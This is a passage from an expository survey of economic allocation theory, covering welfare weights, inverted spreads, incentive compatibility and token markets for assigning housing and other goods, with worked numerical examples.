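which is a symmetric curve with its peak at α/(2(1 − α)). P gets a block of length ½ centred on the peak, as long as the block fits between 0 and 1. This is the case when α is between 1/3 and 0.6. Below 1/3, P gets the bottom half of the goods, and above 0.6 the top half.

| Weight on P | Qualities P gets | P's utility | I's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.583 |
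| 0.4 | 0.083 to 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.535 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.396 |
| 0.55 | 0.361 to 0.861 | 0.611 | 0.272 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.083 |
| A common draw | all of them | 0.5 | 0.333 |

With equal weights, P does no better than in a common draw, and I gets the whole gain. Giving P a weight slightly above 0.5 would leave both types better off than in the draw.

If the block is centred at c, P's utility is c and I's is 31/48 − c². The efficient edge of the utility possibility set is therefore part of a parabola, with slope −2c. Each point between its ends is optimal for only one ratio of weights, α/(1 − α) = 2c. The slope ranges from −0.5 to −1.5. Unlike in Arrow's case, the edge ends well before it becomes vertical, so its end points are also optimal for some positive weights.

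### Trading away an inverted spread

Suppose the office swaps the two types' goods, so that I gets the qualities from 0.25 to 0.75 and P gets the rest. P's utility is still 0.5, but I's falls from 0.396 to 0.271. This allocation has an *inverted spread*, meaning that a more risk-averse type holds one good that is better and another that is worse than some good held by a less risk-averse type.

A trade between the two types can reduce the spread. Suppose P trades equal chances of goods with qualities 0.2 and 0.8 for I's chance of a good with quality 0.5. P is indifferent, because the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5. For I, the good with quality 0.5 is worth 0.25, and the equal chances are worth (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. Each percentage point of chance they exchange therefore raises I's expected utility by 0.0009 and leaves P's unchanged.

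For other utility functions, P may be indifferent only if the chances of the better and the worse good are unequal. Because the types are ordered by risk aversion, type I then strictly prefers the spread. The trade involves only types P and I and leaves the total use of every good unchanged. So no allocation with an inverted spread is Pareto efficient.

A common draw always has an inverted spread if there are at least two types, because everyone has a chance of getting each good. Besides inverted spreads, the planner only has to avoid *disposal*, which means leaving a better good unused while someone receives a worse one or nothing.

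### The equivalence for any number of types

The central theorem is that, among feasible allocations, these three sets are the same:

1. The allocations with no disposal and no inverted spread.
2. The allocations that are first-best for some strictly positive weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$.
3. The Pareto-efficient allocations.

Ortoleva and colleagues explain the theorem by imagining a market. By the second welfare theorem, every efficient allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some endowments. An inverted spread would allow a profitable trade, so an efficient allocation cannot have one. Conversely, without an inverted spread, no two people can gain by trading, and they add that larger groups cannot either. So the allocation is an equilibrium and therefore efficient.

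This is only their intuition, and they note in a footnote that the proof uses other arguments. The step from pairs to larger groups needs its own proof, as the rotation of apples, beans and coffee showed. Their proof in the appendix avoids trade among large groups by constructing welfare weights for every allocation in the first set. An allocation that maximizes welfare with positive weights is efficient, and an efficient allocation has no disposal and no inverted spread, so the three sets are the same.

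### Building an allocation out of blocks

Without an inverted spread, no other type can hold goods between type 1's best and worst, because all the others are less risk-averse. Without disposal, none of those goods go unused, so type 1 gets a single block of goods. Once this block is removed and the gap closed, type 2 is the most risk-averse type left, so it gets a single block of what remains, and so on down to type N. This procedure can produce every allocation without disposal or an inverted spread, and every allocation it produces is efficient.

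When we put type 1's block back, it may split type 2's goods into two pieces. At most k − 1 other types can split type k's goods in this way, so those goods form at most k separate blocks.

We can count the blocks in the whole allocation by starting with a row of goods for type N, which is one block, and inserting the other types in reverse order. Each new type adds its own block and can split one existing block in two, so it adds at most two blocks. The total is therefore at most 1 + 2(N − 1) = 2N − 1.

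Two types allow three patterns, and three types allow 17. In one of the 17, the goods go, from best to worst, to types 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, with the more risk-averse types nested inside the others. In another, the order is 3, 1, 3, 2, 3, so type 3 has three separate blocks.

### From blocks to weights

For an allocation built in this way, the proof gives each type a curve $\alpha_i u_i(x) + b_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is a positive weight and $b_i$ a constant. The aim is to make each type's curve the highest exactly where that type holds the goods.

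1. *Start with the least risk-averse type.* Set $\alpha_N = 1$ and $b_N = 0$, so the first curve is $u_N$.

2. *Add the next type.* Let v be the highest of the curves so far at each x, and suppose that type k's block lies between goods held by less risk-averse types. Let $x_k$ be its best good and $x^k$ its worst. Choose type k's curve so that it meets v at both ends of the block, which requires

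$$\alpha_k = \frac{v(x_k) - v(x^k)}{u_k(x_k) - u_k(x^k)}.$$

   Both differences are positive, because all the curves fall as the goods get worse. So the weight is positive.

3. *Check the curve between and beyond these two points.* Type k is more risk-averse than every type already included. By the argument about g, its curve minus any one of theirs has a single peak. Its curve minus v is the smallest of these differences, and the minimum of several such single-peaked functions also has a single peak. The difference is zero at both ends of the block, so it is positive inside and negative outside.

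4. *Deal with blocks at the edge.* If type k's goods are all better than those of the less risk-averse types, use the best good of all in place of $x_k$. If they are all worse, use $\bar X$ in place of $x^k$.

5. *Repeat until type 1 is included.*

In an example with three types, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| | Mass | Utility | Qualities held | Weight | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
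| Type 1 | 0.2 | 2z − z² | 0.6 to 0.8 | 7/3 | −1.6 |
| Type 2 | 0.2 | z | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.08 |
| Type 3 | 0.6 | z² | 0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Type 3's curve is z². Type 2's curve has to meet it at 0.2 and 0.4, where the heights are 0.04 and 0.16. The heights differ by 0.12 and type 2's utility differs by 0.2, so type 2's weight is 0.12/0.2 = 0.6. Type 1's curve has to meet z² at 0.6 and 0.8. The heights there differ by 0.28 and type 1's utility differs by 0.12, so type 1's weight is 0.28/0.12 = 7/3.

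It remains to show that the allocation is first-best for these weights. Let v now be the highest of all N curves, and compare the allocation q with any other allocation q′ that has no disposal. No good can contribute more than v(x) to the sum of the curves, so

$$\sum_i \mu_i\big(\alpha_i V_i(q'_i) + b_i\big) \le \int_0^{\bar X} v(x) f(x)\,dx = \sum_i \mu_i\big(\alpha_i V_i(q_i) + b_i\big).$$

The equality holds because under q every good goes to a type whose curve is highest at that good. The constants add the same amount to both sides, since everyone gets exactly one good under both allocations. So the weighted sum is at least as high under q as under q′. An allocation with disposal cannot do better, because the planner could improve it by handing out the unused good.

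### Prices for the same allocation

The proof ends with the weights, but we can also get market prices from the same curves. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes competitive markets as "computing" an allocation that maximizes a weighted sum of utilities. Here we can start with the weighted sum and work out the market prices.

The planner faces two kinds of limits: the supply of each good, and one good per person. Let p(x) be the Lagrange multiplier for the supply of good x, and let $s_i$ be the multiplier for one more good for a member of type i. At the planner's optimum,

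$$\alpha_i u_i(x) \le p(x) + s_i$$

for every type and every good, with equality when type i holds the good. Unused goods have a price of zero. The prices are therefore

$$p(x) = \max\Big(0,\ \max_i\big(\alpha_i u_i(x) - s_i\big)\Big).$$

We can get the missing numbers from the constants in the proof by setting $s_i = v(\bar X) - b_i$. The price of a good is then the height of the highest curve at that good, minus its height at the worst good in use.

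Now give each member of type i a budget $w_i$ equal to the cost of their lottery. Suppose that they consider some other lottery q, which costs no more than $w_i$ and offers at most one good. Averaging the inequality above over q gives

$$\alpha_i V_i(q) \le w_i + s_i = \alpha_i V_i(q_i).$$

The equality holds because they pay $w_i$ for their own lottery and hold only goods for which the inequality is exact. As in Border's proof for concave utilities, the positive weight then makes $q_i$ the best lottery they can afford. Everyone's purchases add up to the goods in use, and the rest are free, so this is a competitive equilibrium. The same inequality shows that no cheaper lottery is as good, which is the property Hylland and Zeckhauser needed for an equilibrium to be efficient. The argument therefore also works from equilibrium to efficiency.

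In the example with three types, the worst good costs 0 and the best costs 1. The budgets are about 0.52 for type 1, 0.10 for type 2 and 0.36 for type 3. A member of type 2 could buy a 10% chance of the best good and otherwise take the worst one for free, which would be worth 0.1. The goods between 0.2 and 0.4 on average cost 0.10 and are worth 0.3, so the member buys those instead.

### Why pairs are enough

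In the rotation of apples, beans and coffee, each pair of people had weights under which neither would trade, but the three ratios of weights were inconsistent. This construction adds the types in order, and each new curve has a weight and a constant, which are just enough to make it meet the highest existing curve at both ends of a block. The single peak ensures that the new type doesn't conflict with any other type elsewhere.

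Ranking the goods alike is not enough for this. In the next table, three people rank six goods in the same order, and each person has a 50% chance of getting each of two goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 | Good 5 | Good 6 | Holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 4 |
| Bob | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 and 6 |
| Cara | 14 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 5 |

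No two of Ann, Bob and Cara can gain by trading. Ann's utility is twice Bob's for each of the four goods they hold, so they have the same preferences over lotteries of these goods. If we double Cara's utilities, they match Bob's for three of the four goods that she and Bob hold, and she already holds the fourth, which she values more than he does. If we instead double Ann's utilities and subtract 18, the same is true of Cara and Ann.

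All three can gain together, though. Suppose Ann trades good 1 for Cara's good 2, Bob trades good 3 for Ann's good 4, and Cara trades good 5 for Bob's good 6. Each person loses 1 on one swap and gains 2 on the other. Ann's expected utility rises from 13 to 13.5, Bob's from 3 to 3.5, and Cara's from 6.5 to 7.

The theorem does not apply because we cannot order these people by risk aversion. Ann and Bob lose the same amount of utility going from good 1 to good 2. On each of the next three steps down, Ann loses two or three times as much as Bob, but on the last step she loses only half as much. For either of them to count as more risk-averse throughout, the ratio of Ann's loss to Bob's would have to move in one direction.

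When such an order exists, an office can identify every efficient allocation from the shared ranking and the order of the types. This is because whether there is an inverted spread depends only on who holds which goods and on the order of the types. If I's utility were z³ instead of z², the efficient allocations would be the same, although most of them would need different weights. To choose among the efficient allocations, the planner still has to decide on weights, and calculating the first-best for given weights requires the actual utilities.

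### Strength of feeling without numbers

Calling one type more risk-averse describes how its members choose among lotteries, but it is less clear that this also measures who cares more. Gerasimou notes the common criticism that utilities derived from such choices mix the strength of a person's preferences with the person's attitude to risk. Two people might want an early flat equally badly and still differ in their willingness to gamble. This criticism does not affect the theorem about efficiency, because whether two people would agree to trade chances depends only on their choices among lotteries. But it is a reason to be cautious about reading P's and I's utilities as degrees of need.

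In the July 2026 version of his paper, Gerasimou assigns n whole goods to n people without using lotteries or utility numbers. Instead, each person ranks all n(n − 1)/2 possible improvements, such as getting a flat now rather than in a year.

To compare people, he assumes that someone who ranks an improvement higher on their own list wants it more. Suppose two people swap two goods between one Pareto-efficient allocation and another, and both prefer the same good. The better allocation for that pair gives the preferred good to the person who ranks the improvement higher. One allocation *intensity-dominates* another if it does at least as well for every such pair and strictly better for at least one. A Pareto-efficient allocation that no other intensity-dominates is *intensity-efficient*.

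If the office had one flat of each kind, getting a flat now instead of in a year would rank second among an urgent household's three improvements and last among a patient household's. So if the patient household has the flat that is ready now and the urgent one has to wait a year, swapping their flats is better under the criterion. The criterion doesn't determine who should get a flat now and who should wait three years, because both households rank that improvement first.

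The swap makes the patient household worse off, and any other reallocation of whole flats would also hurt somebody. Gerasimou can therefore choose among such allocations only by judging whose gain matters more. Trading away an inverted spread requires no such judgment because nobody loses.

His criterion can also conflict with that of a planner who adds up utilities. In one of his examples, three football fans value tickets for three matches.

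| | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $800 |
| Fan 2 | $100 | $40 | $20 |
| Fan 3 | $20 | $30 | $50 |

Fan 3 gets match 3, and the other two both prefer match 1 to match 2. A planner who maximizes total dollar value gives match 1 to fan 1, who values it $500 more than match 2, while fan 2 values it only $60 more. Gerasimou's criterion gives match 1 to fan 2, because fan 2 gains more from moving from match 2 to match 1 than from moving from match 3 to match 2, and the reverse is true for fan 1. This keeps a rich fan from winning just because their dollar values are larger, but it also ignores how large the differences are. Gerasimou takes no position on which answer is better when the dollar values are available.

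Intensity-efficient allocations always exist for three people and three goods, but not always for four or more, because dominance can be cyclic. Cases where none exists were very rare in Gerasimou's simulations, which put no restrictions on people's preferences. He also proves that an intensity-efficient allocation exists if everyone ranks the goods alike and the people can be ordered by how highly they rank every improvement. Ordering people this way is much more demanding than ordering them by risk aversion, because it is possible only if all their lists are identical. Everyone's list contains the same improvements and the same ranks, so a person who ranks one improvement higher than someone else does must rank another lower.

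In Gerasimou's procedure for using this information, people first choose goods in a random order. The procedure then checks their lists for pairs who should swap. The result is either the original allocation or one that intensity-dominates it. The number of questions and comparisons grows only with the square of the number of goods, but people can sometimes get a better good by misreporting which improvements matter most to them.

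## 2021 to 2026: When the planner cannot see people's types

The second welfare theorem lets a planner reach any efficient allocation by choosing people's endowments, but the planner has to know which endowment each person should get. One of the efficient plans for the flats gave patient households 3 tokens and urgent households half a token. An office that can only ask households for their type could not carry out this plan. An urgent household would have an expected utility of 2 if it told the truth and 6.5 if it claimed to be patient, because it would then get an even chance of a flat now or in one year. If all 200 households claimed to be patient, the office would need 100 flats today, but it has only 50.

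An allocation is *incentive compatible* if no type prefers another type's allocation to its own. The plan with equal budgets is incentive compatible because patient households prefer a guaranteed flat in one year, while urgent households prefer equal chances of getting a flat now or in three years. When types are hidden, the *second-best* is the incentive-compatible allocation that maximizes weighted welfare.

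Tax authorities have the same difficulty, because a government that wants to help people with low earning ability sees only their income. As O'Reilly's *Public Finance* explains, people choose how much to earn, so a tax on income is not a lump-sum tax. Expected transfers can also change behaviour. In *History*, Hammond considers a government that sets new transfers every period, so people take later transfers into account when they decide how much to invest.

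### Hammond's argument and the missing step

In a large population, one person's report does not affect prices. Hammond showed in 1979 that people then have no reason to lie if and only if everyone whom the planner cannot tell apart chooses from the same menu. If nobody gains by lying, each person already has the bundle they like best on a menu of the bundles meant for all these types. Conversely, if everyone picks their favourite from a common menu, a lie can only get them another bundle on it, which they like no better.

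Efficiency adds a second requirement. In a setting with money, *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) describes an efficient procedure as one where people choose from personal budget sets with a common market price. If everyone faces the same prices and the same menu, it seems they must also have the same wealth. Hammond concluded that transfers could not depend on hidden types.

This does not quite follow, because the menu may contain only a few bundles. Hammond's later survey gives an example with scholars and prodigals, to which we can add numbers. Books and luxuries each cost 1. Both types have logarithmic utility, but scholars spend 80% of their wealth on books and prodigals spend 20%. A scholar has 10 to spend and gets 8 books and 2 luxuries. A prodigal has 12.5 and gets 2.5 books and 10 luxuries. The allocation is efficient, and the scholar is poorer but would not swap, because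 the prodigal has so few books. If the planner offers just these two bundles, everyone reports their type truthfully.

With only scholars and prodigals, prodigals could be up to 2.3 times as rich as scholars before scholars began to lie. If there are also people who like to spend 30%, 40% and so on up to 70% on books, prodigals can be at most about 15% richer than scholars, because each type must also be unwilling to imitate its neighbour. With a type at every percentage point, the limit is 1.4%, and with a continuous range of types it is zero. Someone who imitates a close neighbour gets almost the right mix of goods, and the loss from the wrong mix shrinks with the square of the difference in tastes. If the steps between types are a tenth as long, each step therefore allows about a hundredth of the wealth difference. There are ten times as many steps, so the total difference allowed falls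 to about a tenth.

*A Note on Incentives in Large Economies* (Champsaur and Laroque, 1982) gave conditions under which efficient procedures that treat everyone alike do lead to competitive allocations. In Hammond's version of the corrected result, the types must form a connected range along which preferences change smoothly. The restriction applies only to characteristics the planner cannot see. A pension scheme, for example, can pay people according to their date of birth because officials have a record of it.

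### When the first-best survives

With only two types, an efficient allocation can favour one of them. Ortoleva and colleagues show by how much when people rank the goods alike. If either the less risk-averse type I or the more risk-averse type P gets all the best goods, the other type will lie about which type it is. But if P gets a block of middle-ranked goods and I gets a lottery between better and worse ones, each may prefer its own allocation to the other's.

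As P's block moves from the worst goods towards the best, P at first prefers I's lottery, and by the end I prefers P's block. When P is indifferent between the two, I still strictly prefers the lottery because I is less risk-averse, so the block can move a little further before I starts to lie. Every position in this range is the first-best for some welfare weight, and these weights form a closed interval.

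In the earlier example, quality z is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each type has a mass of ½, type P's utility is z and type I's is z². If P's block has its centre at c, P gets c from it and would get 1 − c from I's lottery, so P tells the truth if c is at least 0.5. Type I gets 31/48 − c² from its lottery and would get c² + 1/48 from P's block, so it tells the truth if c is at most √(5/16), or about 0.559. Since the weight α on P satisfies α/(1 − α) = 2c, the first-best is incentive compatible for weights from 0.5 to about 0.528, and the planner loses nothing in this range by not seeing types.

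### Why some people may get nothing

Outside that interval, the planner has to give something up. Suppose patient households value a flat now, in one year and in three years at 10, 9 and 8, while urgent households still value them at 10, 3 and 1. Having no flat is worth 0 to both types. There are 100 households of each type, and the planner weights them equally.

| Plan | Patient households get | Urgent households get | Expected utility (patient, urgent) | Total |
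|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 50 in one year, 50 in three | 50 now, 50 in one year | 8.5, 6.5 | 1,500 |
| Second-best | 60 in one year, 40 in three | 50 now, 40 in one year, 10 no flat | 8.6, 6.2 | 1,480 |
| Equal budgets | 100 in one year | 50 now, 50 in three years | 9, 5.5 | 1,450 |
| Common draw | a quarter now, half in one year, a quarter in three | the same | 9, 4.25 | 1,325 |

Under the first-best plan, a patient household would claim to be urgent, because the lottery for urgent households is worth 9.5 to it. If the office has to house everyone, its best plan is the one with equal budgets. If it doesn't, it can do better by leaving ten of the three-year flats empty and ten urgent households without a flat.

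An urgent household loses only 1 when it loses a three-year flat, but a patient household that lied about its type would lose 8. So for each three-year flat it leaves empty, the office can swap four of the patient households' one-year flats for urgent households' three-year flats without making anyone want to lie. The urgent households gain 8 from the exchange and lose 1 from the empty flat, and the patient ones lose 4, so the total rises by 3.

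The office must commit to leaving the ten flats empty after the draw, even though ten families are still homeless. If households expected it to hand the flats out afterwards, the urgent lottery would be worth 9.4 to a patient household, and patient households would falsely claim to be urgent. It is hard to imagine a real housing office keeping this commitment. Ortoleva and colleagues also find that the second-best keeps its general shape when the planner must serve everyone. A planner who could instead lower the quality of some goods would never want to.

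With two types, the second-best allocation always gives P one block of goods. It gives I some better goods, along with worse goods, a chance of nothing, or both. It never has an inverted spread, because trading one away gives neither type a new reason to lie. After the trade, I's lottery is worth as much to P as before, and P's lottery is worth less to I.

It follows that P and I cannot both be indifferent between the two lotteries. If they were, giving everyone an average of the two would be equally good, but this average would have an inverted spread. It also follows that the second-best is unique, because an even mixture of two different solutions would also be a solution but would not give P a single block.

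The quality example shows how the second-best changes with the weights.

| Weight on P | Qualities P gets | Qualities left unused | P's utility | I's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.238 to 0.738 | 0 to 0.155 | 0.488 | 0.405 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | none | 0.5 | 0.396 |
| 0.528 or more | 0.309 to 0.809 | none | 0.559 | 0.333 |
| A common draw | all of them | none | 0.5 | 0.333 |

At a weight of 0.4, about 31% of people of type I get nothing, and type P does worse than in a common draw. Type P always does worse than in the draw when the second-best allocation leaves goods unused. If all goods are used, no type does worse than in the draw, and a type that is indifferent between lying and telling the truth does exactly as well.

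### More than two types

Some of these results still hold with any finite number of types. If no type's utility function is a combination of the others', the second-best is still unique, and each good goes entirely to one type or stays unused. A common draw is therefore never optimal. There also cannot be a cycle in which each type is indifferent between its own lottery and the next type's. The first-best is still incentive compatible for a range of weights.

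The argument against inverted spreads does not extend to the case where the planner cannot see people's types. When two types trade to remove an inverted spread, a third type may prefer one of the new lotteries to its own and misreport its type to get it.

Ortoleva and colleagues simulated types that differ in how fast they discount a delay. They drew 100,000 discount rates evenly between 0 and 2 and grouped them at random into populations of 2 to 10 types. At a rate of 2, a year's delay reduces a good's value by 86%. The types had equal masses and weights, and the goods arrived evenly over five years, 1.5 per person in total.

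On average, the second-best gave substantially more welfare than a common draw, though less than the first-best. All three welfare levels flattened out as the number of types grew. The simulation therefore suggests that finding out people's types is still worthwhile when there are ten types. It covers only exponential discounting with equal weights, and the procedure needs the exact distribution of discount rates, which a real planner would have to estimate.

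### Equal budgets

A planner who knows less can give everyone the same budget of tokens, so that nobody gains by lying. The common draw is within everyone's budget, and in Ortoleva and colleagues' model every type buys something it prefers to that draw. The most risk-averse type buys a block of goods in the middle of the ranking, the next type buys the goods on either side of that block, and so on outwards to the least risk-averse type, which buys the best and worst goods.

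*Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) shows that nobody envies anyone else's lottery even if people do not maximize expected utility. The prices still exist as long as preferences are continuous and convex.

In the quality example, the price formula gives the equal-budget allocation. If the best good costs 1, P's block costs c² + 1/16 and I's lottery costs 31/48 − c². These are equal when c² = 7/24, so P gets the qualities from about 0.29 to 0.79. The utilities are 0.540 for P and 0.354 for I, both higher than in a common draw.

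This allocation is the first-best for a weight of about 0.519 on P. A planner with equal weights would choose the block from 0.25 to 0.75, so equal budgets do not correspond to equal weights. The market still achieves 97% of the possible gain over a common draw, measured at equal weights.

The gap can be larger. With two types that discount delays at different rates, Ortoleva and colleagues find that the market matches the equally weighted second-best only for pairs of discount rates along a thin line. The market does worst when type P is very patient. Part of the reason is that a market never leaves useful goods unused, but a considerable gap remains even if the planner has to serve everyone.

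This is consistent with the first welfare theorem, which only rules out changes that help somebody and harm nobody. In the table of flats, moving from equal budgets to the second-best raises an urgent household's utility from 5.5 to 6.2 and lowers a patient household's from 9 to 8.6. The total is higher because the planner counts the urgent household's gain for more than the patient household's loss. The second-best is not Pareto efficient, since ten flats stand empty.

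If the planner uses unequal budgets instead, people may lie about their type. At equal weights, the prices in the quality example require a budget of about 0.31 for P and 0.40 for I. If the office handed out these budgets as tokens, P would claim to be I and buy a good of quality 0.58 instead of one worth 0.5 on average. The office can avoid this by offering only the two finished lotteries, as the planner did with the scholars and prodigals.

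That requires the office to stop people trading with each other. Suppose a member of P claims to be I and then meets a real member of I before the draw. The member of P gives up small, equal chances of qualities 0 and 0.95 in exchange for the same chances of 0.2 and 0.8. For P, total quality rises from 0.95 to 1. For I, the sum of squared qualities rises from 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 to 0.95² = 0.90. Both gain, and the member of P now does better by lying.

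Hammond's *Multilaterally Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Random Aumann–Hildenbrand Macroeconomies* shows that if small groups can lie and trade on the side but cannot gain from it, everyone must face ordinary per-unit prices and transfers that do not depend on hidden types. His survey shows that this holds without assuming efficiency or a smooth range of types. So an office that cannot prevent side trades can only use the equal-budget market, unless it can see some difference between people.

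### Other ways to find those in need

Planners often have some information about need, and they can look for more in the choices people make. *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms* (Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers, 2023) defines a person's welfare weight as the social value of giving them one unit of money, which the planner cannot see. If the planner promised better terms to people who expected low future earnings, everyone would claim to expect them. The planner can only use visible labels, such as current income, and people's willingness to pay.

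Charging less than the market price can then be the best policy in two cases. In the first, the label identifies a group whose members all want the good and for whom money is worth more, on average, than it is to the office. In the second, a low willingness to pay is a strong sign of need among people with the same label. Akbarpour and colleagues find that otherwise it is often better to charge market prices and use the revenue to help people.

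In *Targeting Without Transfers*, Tokarski (2026) asks whether pickiness can reveal need when the planner cannot use money. Suppose there are 100 people and 50 units of each of two goods. Half the people are in great need, and value a unit of their favourite good at 10 and a unit of the other at 9. The rest value a unit of their favourite at 6 and the other good at 0. Each good is the favourite of half the people in each group. With equal budgets, everybody gets one unit of their favourite, and total welfare is 800.

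If the planner instead offers a choice between 0.7 units of one good and 0.65 units of each, the people with the greater need take the bundle, which is worth 12.35 to them, and the others take the single good, which is worth 4.2 to them. Total welfare rises to 827.5. The plan is not Pareto efficient, because people with bundles could trade with each other until each had only their favourite good. But if people expected those trades, that would change which option they chose. Tokarski shows that such a menu, with the best quantities, is efficient among incentive-compatible plans.

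The approach depends on needy people being less picky. Tokarski cites evidence of this from affordable housing in the United States, but expects the opposite for some specialized schools. If the people with the greatest need are pickier, the equal-budget market often maximizes welfare. He also shows that when the planner can tell groups apart, it is usually better to divide the supply according to which goods each group values especially highly than to give each group its own budget in a shared token market.

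A planner may also have imperfect evidence about individuals, such as a test score or a house inspection. In *Optimal assignment mechanisms with imperfect verification* (Pereyra and Silva, 2023), each person chooses a track before the evidence comes in. One track offers a good object to those with fairly strong evidence but nothing to those with weak evidence. Another makes the good object harder to get but offers more protection against getting nothing. People with greater need expect stronger evidence, so they choose the riskier track. Here too, the best plan may leave objects unused while some people get none. If everyone must get an object, offering a choice of tracks does not help, and the planner should rely on the evidence alone.

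Asking people how strongly they care does not always help either. In *Filling Positions Without Transfers* (2026), a designer wants to fill positions of different quality, and people can turn down the position they draw. If how strongly people care is independent of their outside options, and a convexity condition holds, a single lottery for everyone does as well as any menu of lotteries. By contrast, the planner in Ortoleva and colleagues' model, who cares about the participants' welfare, can always improve on a single lottery.

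Allowing payments limits the welfare lost to hidden information. Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets*, prove that the second-best keeps at least about 88.8% of first-best welfare when people's values are independent, participation is voluntary and the planner does not expect to run a deficit. The result applies to trade between one buyer and one seller and to a broad class of matching markets. The loss reaches about 11% in the worst case.

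### Weights still work, but prices may not

When people can lie about their types, a planner can only compare incentive-compatible plans. A feasible, incentive-compatible plan is *constrained efficient* if no other such plan makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Prescott and Townsend (1984) show in *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* that constrained efficient plans still maximize a weighted sum of utilities if lotteries are available.

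Lotteries matter because averaging two plans can give people a reason to lie about their type, even if neither plan does so alone. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her money and it rains half the time. One plan gives Ann 4 for certain and gives Bob 16 if it rains and nothing if it is dry. Ann's expected utility would be 2 with either allocation, so she has no reason to claim Bob's type. Another plan gives Ann 4 for certain and gives Bob 16 only if it is dry. If the planner averages the amounts, Bob gets 8 in either weather, which would give Ann a utility of about 2.8, so she would lie. If the planner tosses a coin to choose between the plans instead, Bob's allocation would still give her an expected utility of only 2.

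In general, Ann's expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the condition that she does not prefer Bob's lottery is a linear inequality:

$$V_{\text{Ann}}(q_{\text{Ann}}) \ge V_{\text{Ann}}(q_{\text{Bob}}).$$

If two plans satisfy the incentive constraints, so does any mixture of them. The set of possible utilities is therefore still convex, and a hyperplane supporting it at a constrained-efficient point gives the welfare weights. With finitely many goods and types, the incentive constraints only add flat sides to a polyhedron. So, as in the case without hidden types, every constrained-efficient plan maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with strictly positive weights.

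Kang and Zheng (2019), in *Necessity of Auctions for Redistributive Optimality*, prove a version for a continuous range of types. A planner assigns one desirable item and one undesirable item, and people can pay each other. Every plan that is efficient under the incentive, participation and budget constraints maximizes a weighted sum, with weights on each person's possible types. Because there are infinitely many types, the hyperplane separates sets of functions, and the weights can be zero for some types or fall entirely on a few.

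Ordinary market prices are harder to find. No prices and budgets can support the second-best plan for the flats if people are free to buy what they like. The plan leaves ten three-year flats unused, so their price would have to be zero, but then the ten urgent households without a flat would take them.

A different kind of market can support the second-best allocation if households trade before they know their own type. Suppose each of the 200 households has an even chance of turning out urgent or patient. Each buys a contract that specifies one lottery for each type, and the only contracts allowed are those under which households would later report their type truthfully. At prices of 8 for a flat now, 1.2 for one in a year and 0 for one in three years, an equal share of the flats is worth 2.6. The second-best contract also costs 2.6, and it is the best one a household can afford. Adding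 a free three-year flat for urgent households would tempt patient ones to lie about their type, so that contract would not be allowed. The market works only if nobody can take an empty flat later.

Prescott and Townsend (1983), in *General Competitive Analysis in an Economy with Private Information*, proved that equilibria exist and are constrained efficient in an economy where people trade lotteries and privately observe changes in their preferences. In a 1984 paper, they found that this also holds when people know their types before trading, as long as a contract uses the same resources whoever buys it. Flats meet this condition because a one-year flat is the same whether an urgent or a patient household lives in it. But when people know their types before trading, they must all start with the same endowment, so the market reaches only some of the constrained-efficient plans.

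Insurance does not meet the condition. A policy that pays 100 after an accident costs the insurer 10 on average for a buyer with a 10% risk and 30 for a buyer with a 30% risk. An insurer that cannot tell the buyers apart has to charge them the same price. Prescott and Townsend conclude that efficient plans are difficult to reach through prices in such economies.
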